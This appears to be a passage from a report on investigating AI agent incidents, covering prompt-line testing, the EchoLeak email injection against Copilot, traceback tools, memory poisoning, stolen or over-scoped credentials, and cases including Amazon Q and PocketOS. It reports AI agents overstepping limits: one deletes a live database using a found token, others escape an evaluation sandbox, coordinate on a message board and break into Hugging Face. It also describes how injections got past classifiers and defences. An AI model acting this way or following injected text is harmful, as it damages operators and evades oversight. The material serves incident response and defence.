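xAI did not publish the number of trials, the rate of bad replies for each setting, or whether any of the three lines was enough on its own. These details matter because removing one line at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the kitchen shop's prompt contains two lines, one telling the agent to keep customers happy at any cost and the other telling it never to disappoint anyone. Engineers replay a case 200 times for each setting and count unauthorised refunds:

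| Lines in the prompt | Unauthorised refunds in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 20 |
| Only the first | 19 |
| Only the second | 18 |
| Neither | 1 |

When either of two lines in a prompt is enough to cause the problem, an engineer who removes only one at a time sees almost no change and wrongly concludes that neither is responsible. The split refunds showed the opposite pattern, in which removing either of two changes looks like a complete fix.

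Testing every combination of eleven lines would take 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 settings, or 409,600 replays at 200 each. To run fewer replays, the engineers can first test the complete prompt and a clean prompt with all eleven lines removed, to confirm that the added text matters. They then remove each line in turn from the complete prompt, and add each line in turn to the clean one. This takes 24 settings in total, or 4,800 replays. The removals show which lines are necessary, and the additions show which are enough by themselves. If neither test explains the behaviour, the engineers can try pairs or larger groups.

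xAI deleted the whole added set, which was safer than deleting only the three lines. It then simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies to check that the problem was gone.

### EchoLeak: an email that directed an assistant

Ezell and colleagues' case study of Microsoft 365 Copilot examined EchoLeak, a weakness that the security company Aim Security demonstrated in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and internal files. To exploit the weakness, an attacker only had to send an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence.

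The attack took effect later, when the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model treated text in the email as an instruction and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee clicked nothing and might have seen at most what looked like a broken image. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past a classifier for prompt injections, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted web domains.

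Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and both published the details in June. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. The attack was a demonstration on a real system, so it proves that an email could direct the assistant but doesn't show how often attackers tried it.

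An investigator facing such an attack today could start with Copilot's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record shows who asked, when, which model version answered, and the identifiers of the emails and files that Copilot read. A record that lists an email from a stranger alongside several confidential files would be a good lead. Another field shows whether Microsoft's classifier detected an injection in a particular source. When the source is an infected SharePoint file, Microsoft's security software adds a reference to it.

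Only a positive entry in that field is useful evidence. EchoLeak worked partly because it got past the classifier, so the log of a similar attack would probably show no detection. The email was also written so that Copilot would not mention it in its answer, which left the employee with no reason to report it.

The log does not contain the full prompt or answer either. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for reconstructing Copilot activity. TechInformed reports that investigators following it use separate compliance tools to get the text of prompts, answers and saved memory. They need the answer to find the suspicious address and the original email to find the instruction.

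Network records may not show where an agent sent data. In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email directed ChatGPT's research agent to send data from a user's inbox to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request could be absent from the records of both the user's browser and their company's computers, because it came from OpenAI's servers. Only OpenAI's logs would then show where the data went.

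### Locating the responsible text afterwards

Once investigators have the full context, they can divide it into passages and replay the case with each one removed. Suppose the context has 60 passages and the return form's hidden line leads to bad refunds in 60% of replays. Ten replays per passage would take 600 replays. If removing a passage had no effect, ten replays in a row without a bad refund would happen only about 0.01% of the time (0.4^10), so that result would be convincing evidence that the passage mattered. The method can fail if the attacker hid the instruction in two places, because removing one copy leaves the other in effect, as with the shop's two prompt lines.

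*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search for long contexts, a task its developers call *context traceback*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into a few large groups of passages.
2. Score each group by how much it contributes to the recorded output, for example by how much less likely the output becomes when the group is missing.
3. Keep the highest-scoring groups, split each in half and score the halves.
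4. Repeat until each group is a single passage.

If a search of 1,024 passages scores eight groups and keeps four in each round, it takes eight rounds and computes 64 scores instead of 1,024. TracLLM also combines several ways of scoring, which makes it less likely to miss a duplicated instruction. Its developers found it more accurate than the existing methods they compared it with, but it can still take hundreds of seconds for one answer. *AttnTrace* (2025), a later method from some of the same researchers, is much faster because it uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

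A team that uses its model through an API can't read attention weights, and many APIs don't return the probabilities used to compute TracLLM's scores. The team could run either method on an open model, but the result would show which passage influences that model, and the API model may respond to something else.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that resembles an injection instead of measuring influence on the output. It splits a document into segments that each make sense on their own, finds those that contain injected instructions, and then looks for accompanying data that belongs to the attacker's task. The last step matters if the shop wants to clean a document and keep using it. Its developers report accurate results against eight existing attacks and eight adaptive ones, which they designed with knowledge of the method. Most detectors are tested less well,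 but attackers may still think of something the developers did not. A segment can also look like an injection without having affected this run.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an action depended on the user's request. It was designed as a live defence, but an investigator could apply its method, *masked re-execution*, to a recorded run. The harness keeps the documents and tool results but replaces the customer's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the material. If the model still outputs the same refund call, instructions in the documents probably caused it.

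In tests on simulated office, banking and travel tasks, MELON cut the success rate of standard attacks to below 1%. It roughly doubles the number of model calls and can block legitimate work. For example, if a customer asks an agent to pay an attached bill, the bill contains much of the information needed to pay it, so the agent may make the same call in both runs.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, including MELON, and adapted their attacks to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. An attacker can defeat masked re-execution with text that takes effect only when the user's real request is present.

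| Method | What it finds | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing passages one by one | Passages necessary for the action | Many replays per passage | Duplicate instructions |
| TracLLM | Passages with the most influence on the output | Up to minutes per answer | Needs probabilities from the model |
| PromptLocate | Segments that look like an injection | A trained detector | Text may be present without having had an effect |
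| Masked re-execution | Whether the action depended on the user's request | About twice the model calls | Text that depends on the real request |

An investigator is in a better position than a live defence, which an attacker has to fool only once. The investigator already knows which action was harmful, can spend hours on one run and can use several methods. The shop could use PromptLocate or masked re-execution to find a suspect passage quickly, then replay the case with that passage replaced by harmless text of the same length.

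### Why memory delays the effect

An injection saved in an agent's memory can cause harm in a later run than the one that read it. Suppose that on 3 March the model reads a hidden line in a return form and saves a note that returns are no longer required. Nothing goes wrong that day. On 20 June another customer asks for a refund, the harness retrieves the note, and the agent pays without requiring a return. The June trace contains the note but not the form. The shop keeps the full text of its runs for 90 days, so it deleted the text of the March run on 1 June.

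The shop can avoid this by storing each note with the ID of the run that wrote it and a copy of its source text, and keeping both for as long as the note exists. Investigators can then trace the note back to the form. They also need to check every run that read the note, because each may have paid a bad refund or saved another note based on the first. Deleting only the original note would leave the later ones in place.

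CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker without access to the agent's memory sends ordinary-looking queries that lead the agent to write and save a false chain of reasoning. When another user later asks about the same patient or product, the agent retrieves this record as an example to follow. In the medical version, the agent used a false rationale for a patient's treatment. The user whose request triggers the harm has done nothing wrong, and ordinary tests reveal the problem only if they happen to mention that patient or product.

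CoSAI's playbook for memory injection has these steps:

1. Monitor new memory entries for changes in meaning, duplicates and suspicious chains of reasoning.
2. If an entry looks suspicious, suspend access to that part of the memory and isolate the session.
3. Send security staff a snapshot of the memory, the trace logs and the queries that the attacker may have used.
4. Compare the entry with earlier harmless ones to confirm the injection.
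5. Delete or relabel the bad records, and reset or retrain the agent if they affected its planning.
6. Record the incident.

The order is good because staff receive a copy of the memory before anyone deletes from it. But the playbook starts with new entries and ends if none looks suspicious, whereas the shop in June would start from a bad refund and an entry more than three months old. The playbook should add a search of the whole memory and of every run that read the bad entry, and then a replay of the June case with the cleaned memory.

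Injected text can last even longer if an AI company trains on users' inputs. CoSAI says investigators should be able to track which inputs went into training data, since resetting the memory doesn't undo the text's influence on a model's weights.

### CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection

CoSAI's separate playbook for prompt injection calls for scanning user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If a pattern appears in a user's input, staff suspend the session and review its history. If it appears in a retrieved document, they filter the document, rank it lower or remove content from it. If it appears in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline. Each response ends with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident register.

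Sorting by source is useful because it leads staff to the right place to repair. The shop would still need to change three things before using the playbook. First, the playbook ends if the scan finds no known pattern, so text as ordinary as EchoLeak's email could pass. A harmful action should start the investigation even when the scan is clean. Second, the route for documents does not pause runs that have already read the text, so an agent halfway through eleven refunds could keep issuing them. Third, the playbook has no step for finding and correcting what the agent has already done.

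The playbook is also designed for incidents caused by an attacker. If xAI's staff had followed it in July, a scan for known attack patterns would probably have missed the old instructions, because xAI had written them itself.

### Prompt cause or weakness of the model?

Engineers disagree about whether to blame a successful injection on the text or on the model that followed it. Those who blame the model can point out that a person reading the same return form would not treat a hidden line as company policy. Ezell and colleagues cite work on *instruction hierarchies*, in which developers train models to prioritize a system prompt over text from users and tools. The model version clearly matters if one version follows the hidden line in 60% of replays and another in 5%.

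The argument for treating it as a prompt cause is that operators can foresee the failure. Reddy and Gujral point out that, unlike a database query, a model's context can't use a fixed format to separate instructions from data. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, because built-in safeguards help but are not sufficient. On this view, an operator who lets a stranger's text lead directly to a payment has made a design mistake, whichever model it uses.

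Under the definition used for replay, both the text and the model version are causes. Ezell and colleagues suggest that different parties can apply complementary remedies, such as filtering inputs better and blocking websites known to contain malicious text. CoSAI similarly makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness and the companies that use it responsible for controlling prompts and context.

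The label can still matter outside the engineering team. The US agencies count an injected action as "instructed", so blaming the model does not by itself make the event a control incident. The label can also give both sides an excuse not to repair anything, if the AI company calls the event a prompt problem and its customer calls it a model problem.

The shop should therefore name the hidden line as the trigger in its report and give the rate at which each available model version followed it. If the rates differ as much as 60% and 5%, the shop should switch to the version with the lower rate and send the results to the AI company. But even at 5%, an attacker who sends 20 forms has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20), so the refund tool still needs to check for a recorded return or damage report before it pays.

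## When a credential is the cause

The thief used the shop's payments token to send a $4,000 request straight to the payment system while the agent was idle, so a better model and a clearer prompt would not have stopped her. Theft like this is the only credential failure that can happen without the agent doing anything. In the others, the agent uses a credential that permits too much, that it shares with someone else, or that nobody gave it.

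### Stolen, too wide, shared or found

An attacker can steal any credential the harness holds, including the API key billed for use of a hosted model. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes an Amazon report on attackers whose agents spent about a month in late 2026 collecting such keys from AI applications exposed to the internet. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which was used to pay for the model requests used in further thefts. A company whose key was in the pool might see a higher AI bill while its own agent's traces looked normal.

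A credential's scope is too wide if it permits actions the task never requires. The shop's agent is allowed to refund at most $200 at a time, but its token permits refunds of any size. A $200 limit on the token would have blocked the thief's $4,000 refund, so the wide scope helped cause the theft. The limit would still have allowed both $170 payments for the mixer, so the wide scope did not help cause the split refund.

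GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes a case of excess scope from July 2026. Researchers at Noma Labs posted a request in a public GitHub repository, with instructions for the AI agent that handled such requests. The agent fetched a file from a private repository in the same organisation and posted its contents publicly. The researchers got past GitHub's guardrails by adding the word "Additionally". If the agent had been unable to read the private repository, it could not have leaked the file, however the request was worded.

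Sharing a credential tends to widen its scope. At the shop, the refund agent needs to make small refunds, a bookkeeping agent needs to read payments, and the staff's refund screen needs to make refunds of any size. A single token for all three has to permit all of this. Likewise, an agent that uses an employee's account can access everything she can, and its actions appear in the logs under her name.

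An agent may also find a credential that nobody gave it, as when Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map. The trace usually contains the step where the agent read the credential. The log of the system it entered shows an identity the operator never assigned to that agent.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article written from GitGuardian's point of view, reports a test of how easily an agent finds such secrets. The company's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave the repository to an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework that tests systems by attacking them. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions asked only for a security assessment without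 mentioning credentials. It also recovered a planted key that remained only in the repository's history.

The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. ARTEX is also designed to look for weaknesses, so the results are poor evidence of how often a refund agent would search for keys. But they show that an agent can still find a key after it has been deleted from a file, so someone has to revoke it.

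### Ten lines from the payment log

The shop's nightly comparison of payments with traces can also help its engineers find the cause of an incident. They count a payment as matching a call if both have the same order and amount and their times agree to within five seconds. Each call can match only one payment. Suppose they take these ten lines from the payment system's log for a Saturday in March, all made with the agent's token:

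| Line | Time in payment log | Refund | Order | Sent from | Refund call in the main harness's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:13:41 | $45 | 6102 | Main server | 09:14:20 |
| 2 | 10:02:10 | $60 | 6088 | Main server | 10:02:49, recorded as an error |
| 3 | 10:02:41 | $60 | 6088 | Main server | 10:03:20 |
| 4 | 11:30:05 | $170 | 6115 | Main server | 11:30:44 |
| 5 | 11:30:09 | $170 | 6115 | Main server | 11:30:48 |
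| 6 | 12:15:22 | $38 | 6097 | Spare server | None |
| 7 | 13:40:56 | $90 | 6120 | Shop's office | None |
| 8 | 14:05:33 | $25 | 6131 | Main server | 14:06:12 |
| 9 | 15:21:18 | $72 | 6109 | Spare server | None |
| 10 | 16:47:02 | $4,000 | 6077 | Unknown address | None |

At first no line matches a call, because the payment system's clock is 40 seconds behind. Once the engineers add 40 seconds to its logged times, lines 1 to 5 and line 8 each come one second after a call.

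Lines 2 and 3 show the double refund for the kettle, which followed the lost reply from the payment system. If the engineers had searched only for successful calls, line 2 would have looked like theft.

The spare copy of the harness, which the shop started for the weekend rush, kept its traces on its own disk. They contain a call for line 6 at 12:16:01 but stop at 15:10, when the disk filled up, so line 9 has no matching call. Line 9 came from the spare server, and the customer's request and the returned goods are both on record, so the agent probably made the payment. The engineers should still mark it as unresolved. Line 7 came from the staff's refund screen, whose log names the employee who approved it.

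Only line 10 is left. The main harness's traces have no gap that afternoon. The spare harness's traces have one, but its code would have rejected any refund above $200, and the request came from an address the shop has never used. The engineers can conclude that someone used the token outside the agent.

The engineers would need more evidence if the agent could run code, because it could then send a payment request from a script. The trace would contain a call to the code tool but no refund call, so they would have to read the scripts and check the server's network log before concluding that the payment was unmatched.

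A match proves only that the agent made the payment. Lines 4 and 5 are the split refund for the mixer, and the engineers still have to look for its cause in the model, the prompt and the harness.

Matching is less reliable in a bigger business whose payment log doesn't include order numbers. Suppose the business pays 1,000 refunds an hour and 2% of them are for exactly $60. A thief's $60 refund then has about a 5% chance of falling within five seconds of an unrelated call for the same amount. If the engineers match payments to calls up to a minute apart, the chance rises to about 49%. The totals would still show one extra payment, but the engineers might pick out the wrong one. The harness can prevent this by attaching a unique number to every call, if the payment system stores it.

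### Address, client, time and session

Other details in the log can support a match, or help when the traces are missing.

| Detail | Normal for the refund agent | Suggests someone else | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | The harness's servers | An address the shop has never used | Cloud servers change addresses; a thief may already be inside the shop's network |
| Client, the name that the calling software sends | The harness's payment library | Another program | Anyone can copy a name, and an update can change it |
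| Time | Shortly after a customer's message | Bursts of requests with no customer waiting | Scheduled jobs also run in bursts |
| Session | An access token that the harness obtained | A token the harness never requested, or one in use at two addresses | Two copies of the harness may share a session |

In October 2026, attackers used stolen credentials belonging to cloud applications from ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that they signed in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes, with four application credentials and from the same range of addresses. They went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a script with a list of targets.

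The attackers also used ARTEX. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft considers bursts of varied, unusual requests from one source a better sign of this framework than any fixed piece of text. But the shop's own agent also works at machine speed, so speed may help distinguish an agent from a person but doesn't show whose agent it was.

Evidence that AI helped in an attack may not show that an agent worked alone. In one case, attackers broke into an internet provider and got round a blocked connection within minutes. Microsoft inferred that AI had helped them but found that the evidence did not establish complete autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*.

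### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft. It uses OAuth tokens to connect to customers' other systems, such as their Salesforce sales databases. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an account by the law firm McDermott, says attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

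Google found that attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases from 8 August until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attackers counted the records of each type in a database, then exported them. They later deleted the export jobs, but this did not affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search the logs for unusual activity by the account Drift used to connect, and published the IP addresses and client names they had seen. Of the 20 addresses, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. One client name, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", is a good search term. Others were the names of common Python libraries,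 which many legitimate programs also use.

A Drift customer could see in its Salesforce logs which actions were taken with the token. It would also have needed Salesloft's records to match the data exports with the chat agent's activity. According to Google, the attackers used the tokens directly, so a different model or prompt in Drift would not have prevented the thefts.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

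The attackers had also searched the exported data for more credentials, including Amazon access keys and passwords, so a company that replaced only its Drift tokens could still have been exposed, for example through a password someone had pasted into a support case.

### A leaked secret and an attacker's agent

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers whose agents searched GitHub for application secrets, which applications use like passwords to prove their identity to other systems. The attackers had been doing this since August, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), and used the secrets that worked to break into companies' Microsoft cloud accounts.

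In one intrusion, an agent found a leaked secret and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as a *service principal*, an identity that belongs to an application instead of a person. Five minutes after its search began, it was taking data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a store for keys and passwords. A batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one. Help Net Security attributes the intrusion to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360 notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software. The five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026).

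For the victim, this was credential theft, whether or not it ran its own agents. The sign-in was valid, so alarms for failed passwords would not have gone off. The failed batch could have been a better clue, because an application built to use that vault would normally request the right version from the start.

The attacker's agent had used a credential that nobody gave it, but it was carrying out the attacker's task, so the intrusion was not a control incident under the US agencies' definition. An intrusion at WorkOS, a platform for software developers, was probably closer to one. A security researcher was testing an agent with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal WorkOS application, which the researcher had not intended. Investigators could not have told from the victims' logs alone whether the person running the agent intended the intrusion.

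Five minutes is much shorter than the hour that many access tokens last, and CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate its leaked keys. The shop therefore can't rely on revoking a stolen token in time. Limits on what the token can do would protect the shop even before anyone discovers the theft.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* summarises another Microsoft investigation that shows how much those limits matter. An attacker used one stolen service principal to map a company's cloud systems for about 15.5 hours. The attacker used another to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, including more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. That identity's roles permitted deletion, and the attacker deleted most of the targeted accounts, though resource locks and deletion protection blocked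 some of the attempts.

Microsoft found the secret for one of the two identities in a public GitHub post, but could not confirm that the attacker got it there. Logs can show which credential someone used without showing how it leaked. The shop may likewise know that a thief has its token well before it finds the contractor's log file.

A thief can also use a credential to create new ones. In the ConnectWise attacks, the security firm Huntress saw an application give itself the top administrator role in a customer's system, and the attackers added new secrets valid until 2028. Replacing the original secret would not have cancelled the new ones. After revoking a credential, responders need to check the logs for any keys, accounts and roles that its holder created.

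### Recording the person and the agent in one token

If an employee at the shop, Priya, asks an agent to make a refund, the payment log should show that the agent acted and that Priya asked it to. A 2020 standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange makes this possible:

1. Priya signs in, and the identity provider gives her a token.
2. The harness sends the identity provider her token and its own, and requests permission to make refunds of up to $200.
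3. The identity provider checks whether this agent may act for Priya. Her token can carry a `may_act` claim that names who may do so.
4. The identity provider issues a new token. Its subject claim, `sub`, names Priya, and its actor claim, `act`, names the refund agent.
5. The payment system checks the new token and writes both names in its log.

If the refund agent passes the job to a payments agent, another exchange can add that agent to the record. The outer `act` claim then names the payments agent, and the one nested inside it names the refund agent. Under the standard, systems must consider only the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request, but the nested names are still useful to investigators.

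The standard also permits *impersonation*, in which the new token names only Priya. A log entry without an actor is therefore weak evidence that a person acted alone. The payment system may ignore the actor claim or leave it out of its log, so the shop should test this with a harmless refund before relying on the claim.

A thief who copies the new token will appear in the log under both names. The shop can reduce this risk by binding the token to a private key that stays on the harness's server, if the payment system supports it. Each request must then carry a proof made with that key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Even an accurate log doesn't show why the agent acted. If a hidden line in a document caused the agent to issue a refund while it was working for Priya, her name would still appear on the refund.

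### What a shared account makes undecidable

Suppose the refund agent, the bookkeeping agent and the staff's refund screen all sign in to the payment system as "payments-service", so the log shows that name beside every payment. If all three programs keep complete records, the engineers can still match each payment to one of them, as they did for line 7. But if the bookkeeping agent keeps no traces and runs on the same server as the refund agent, an unmatched payment from that server could have come from the bookkeeping agent or an intruder. The engineers can't tell which from the payment log, because both would leave the same entry.

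The uncertainty also means the shop can't tell from the log which agent to examine. If the account belongs to an employee, investigators may start by questioning someone who did nothing.

Giving each agent its own identity would solve this part of the problem. Microsoft says its Entra Agent ID product gives each agent a unique identity, a sponsor and its own access policies. The engineers could then tell the two agents apart in the log and would know which sponsor to call. But a thief who obtained an agent's credential would still appear in the log under that agent's name.

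On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these countries specifically on AI agents. According to the summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

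An agent that can refund at most $200 might count as low-risk, but the shop's unlimited token seems to conflict with this advice.

Where a cloud service supports it, the shop can also avoid storing some secrets. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends *managed identities*, which let an application sign in without its developers keeping a secret in the code. This removes one common source of leaks, but the identity still needs narrow permissions in case someone takes over the application.

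### How common are exposed credentials?

The available counts of leaked secrets come mainly from GitGuardian, which has a commercial interest in the problem. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, and verified that 2,117 of them (about 9%) were valid. These files are more closely connected with agents than the rest of the count, but the figures measure leaks, not how many agents share a credential or hold one with too wide a scope. Microsoft (2026) lists credentials written directly into an agent's actions among common configuration mistakes, but the list doesn't show how often companies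 make them.

A company can measure excess scope in its own systems by comparing what each credential permits with what the agent has used it for over the past three months. Any permission the agent didn't use in that time is a candidate for removal. Someone who knows the work should review these permissions first, because a comparison made in November would flag a permission that the agent needs only for returns after Christmas.

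## Incidents with more than one cause

The shop's engineers can now match payments to calls, remove passages from the context, swap model versions and try a narrower token. If they stop at the first test that reveals a cause, they may fix that cause and leave another in place. A fixed list of questions helps if they work through all of it.

### Five questions

Suppose in May a man emails the shop about a late toaster. One paragraph of his email looks like a note from the delivery team and contains a request for the names and addresses on orders 6140 to 6145. The shop numbers its orders consecutively, so anyone can guess a valid number. The agent looks up all six orders and emails him six strangers' addresses.

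| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no | The leaked addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent make the call? | Entries in the affected system's log match calls in the trace | Entries have no matching call, or come from an unknown address | Yes: six database reads match six look-up calls |
| Did text in its context direct the call? | The behaviour becomes much rarer when harmless text replaces the passage | It is about as common without the passage | Yes: 116 leaks in 200 replays with the note, none in 200 without it |
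| Does the earlier model version do the same with the same context? | Both versions do it at similar rates | The earlier version does it much less often | Yes: 109 leaks in 200 replays |
| Should the credential have allowed it? | The task requires this action on this data | The task never requires it | No: the agent needs only the sender's own orders |
| Was the harness, a tool or the environment misconfigured? | A setting differs from what the operator intended, and correcting it stops the behaviour | Settings, limits and tool results are as intended | No: everything worked as designed |

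If the agent did not make the call, its prompt and model can't have caused the harm, so the engineers skip to the last two questions, as they would for the thief's $4,000 refund. Those two questions apply whatever the earlier answers were. The engineers test the text before the model because they can compare two versions of the model fairly only if both get the same context.

A "yes" to the third question makes the upgrade an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the model as a cause, since both versions followed the note in more than half of the replays. The new version leaked 3.5 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +13, so it could still be somewhat worse.

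The engineers then resend the six recorded look-ups with a token limited to the sender's own orders, and the database rejects all of them. They conclude that the incident had two joint causes, the note and the token's scope, because removing either one prevents the leak. The shop can correct only the scope, so that is the root cause.

The fifth answer is "no" because someone at the shop deliberately gave the token access to every order, since that was easier to set up. That was a poor design, but not a misconfiguration. Engineers who looked only for broken settings would have missed it.

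### Amazon Q: a token that let in a prompt

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an editor extension. In July 2025 an outsider added a prompt to the extension's code that told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. AWS said in its security bulletin that the outsider could make the change because a GitHub token in its build configuration had too wide a scope.

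AWS said that a syntax error kept the planted code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. It replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a new version. The person who claimed responsibility reportedly said the prompt was defective on purpose, as a warning about AWS's security. Whether or not the defect was deliberate, AWS's checks did not stop the release that contained the planted code.

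The token in this case belonged to the system that built the agent, and the agent never used it. An investigator who listed only the agent's own tokens would have missed it. Deleting the planted prompt would have made the extension safe that day, but the outsider could have used the token to plant another. The release process also contributed, since a reviewer who compared the new version with the previous one could have noticed an instruction to delete files.

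### PocketOS: a token the agent found

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored the data.

According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane said PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had not known that it also permitted deletion. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed both.

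Railway agreed that the deletion happened but described it differently. It said a customer's AI with a fully permissioned token had called an old interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway later added the delay and restored the data.

Crane emphasised the hosting company's design and Railway emphasised the customer's agent, but both accounts can be true. A token limited to web domains would have made the deletion fail, and a delay before it took effect would have made it easy to reverse. Nobody had asked the agent to delete the volume, so the model's output was also a cause. Only replays could show whether an earlier version of the model would have done the same. The agent's written admission that it had guessed doesn't settle that question, for the same reasons as in the Replit case.

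### Hugging Face: who noticed what

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in software. In July 2026, OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The agents ran in an environment intended to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. Agents using both models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

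Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
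| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Traced a network alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found that agents had taken control of an internal software service; took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut off the intruder's access |
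| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | Both companies | Connected their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed its agents' part in the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes early warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* singles out the June alert. By then, two weeks before the break-in, responders had identified both the evaluation and the message board. But OpenAI says that even in early July its incident response leaders did not recognise how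 significant the agents' communication was. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How the two companies connected their evidence

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. It did not yet know whose agents they were. According to an extract from the company's timeline, posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, its investigators eventually recovered records of about 17,600 actions, partly from logs the intruder had left on a rented code sandbox. OpenAI had the agents' traces but had not connected them with the break-in.

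On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the incident by asking Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

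The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated intruders can find the same leaked token. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software service and the same account on the outside platform. All three are much less likely to match by chance.

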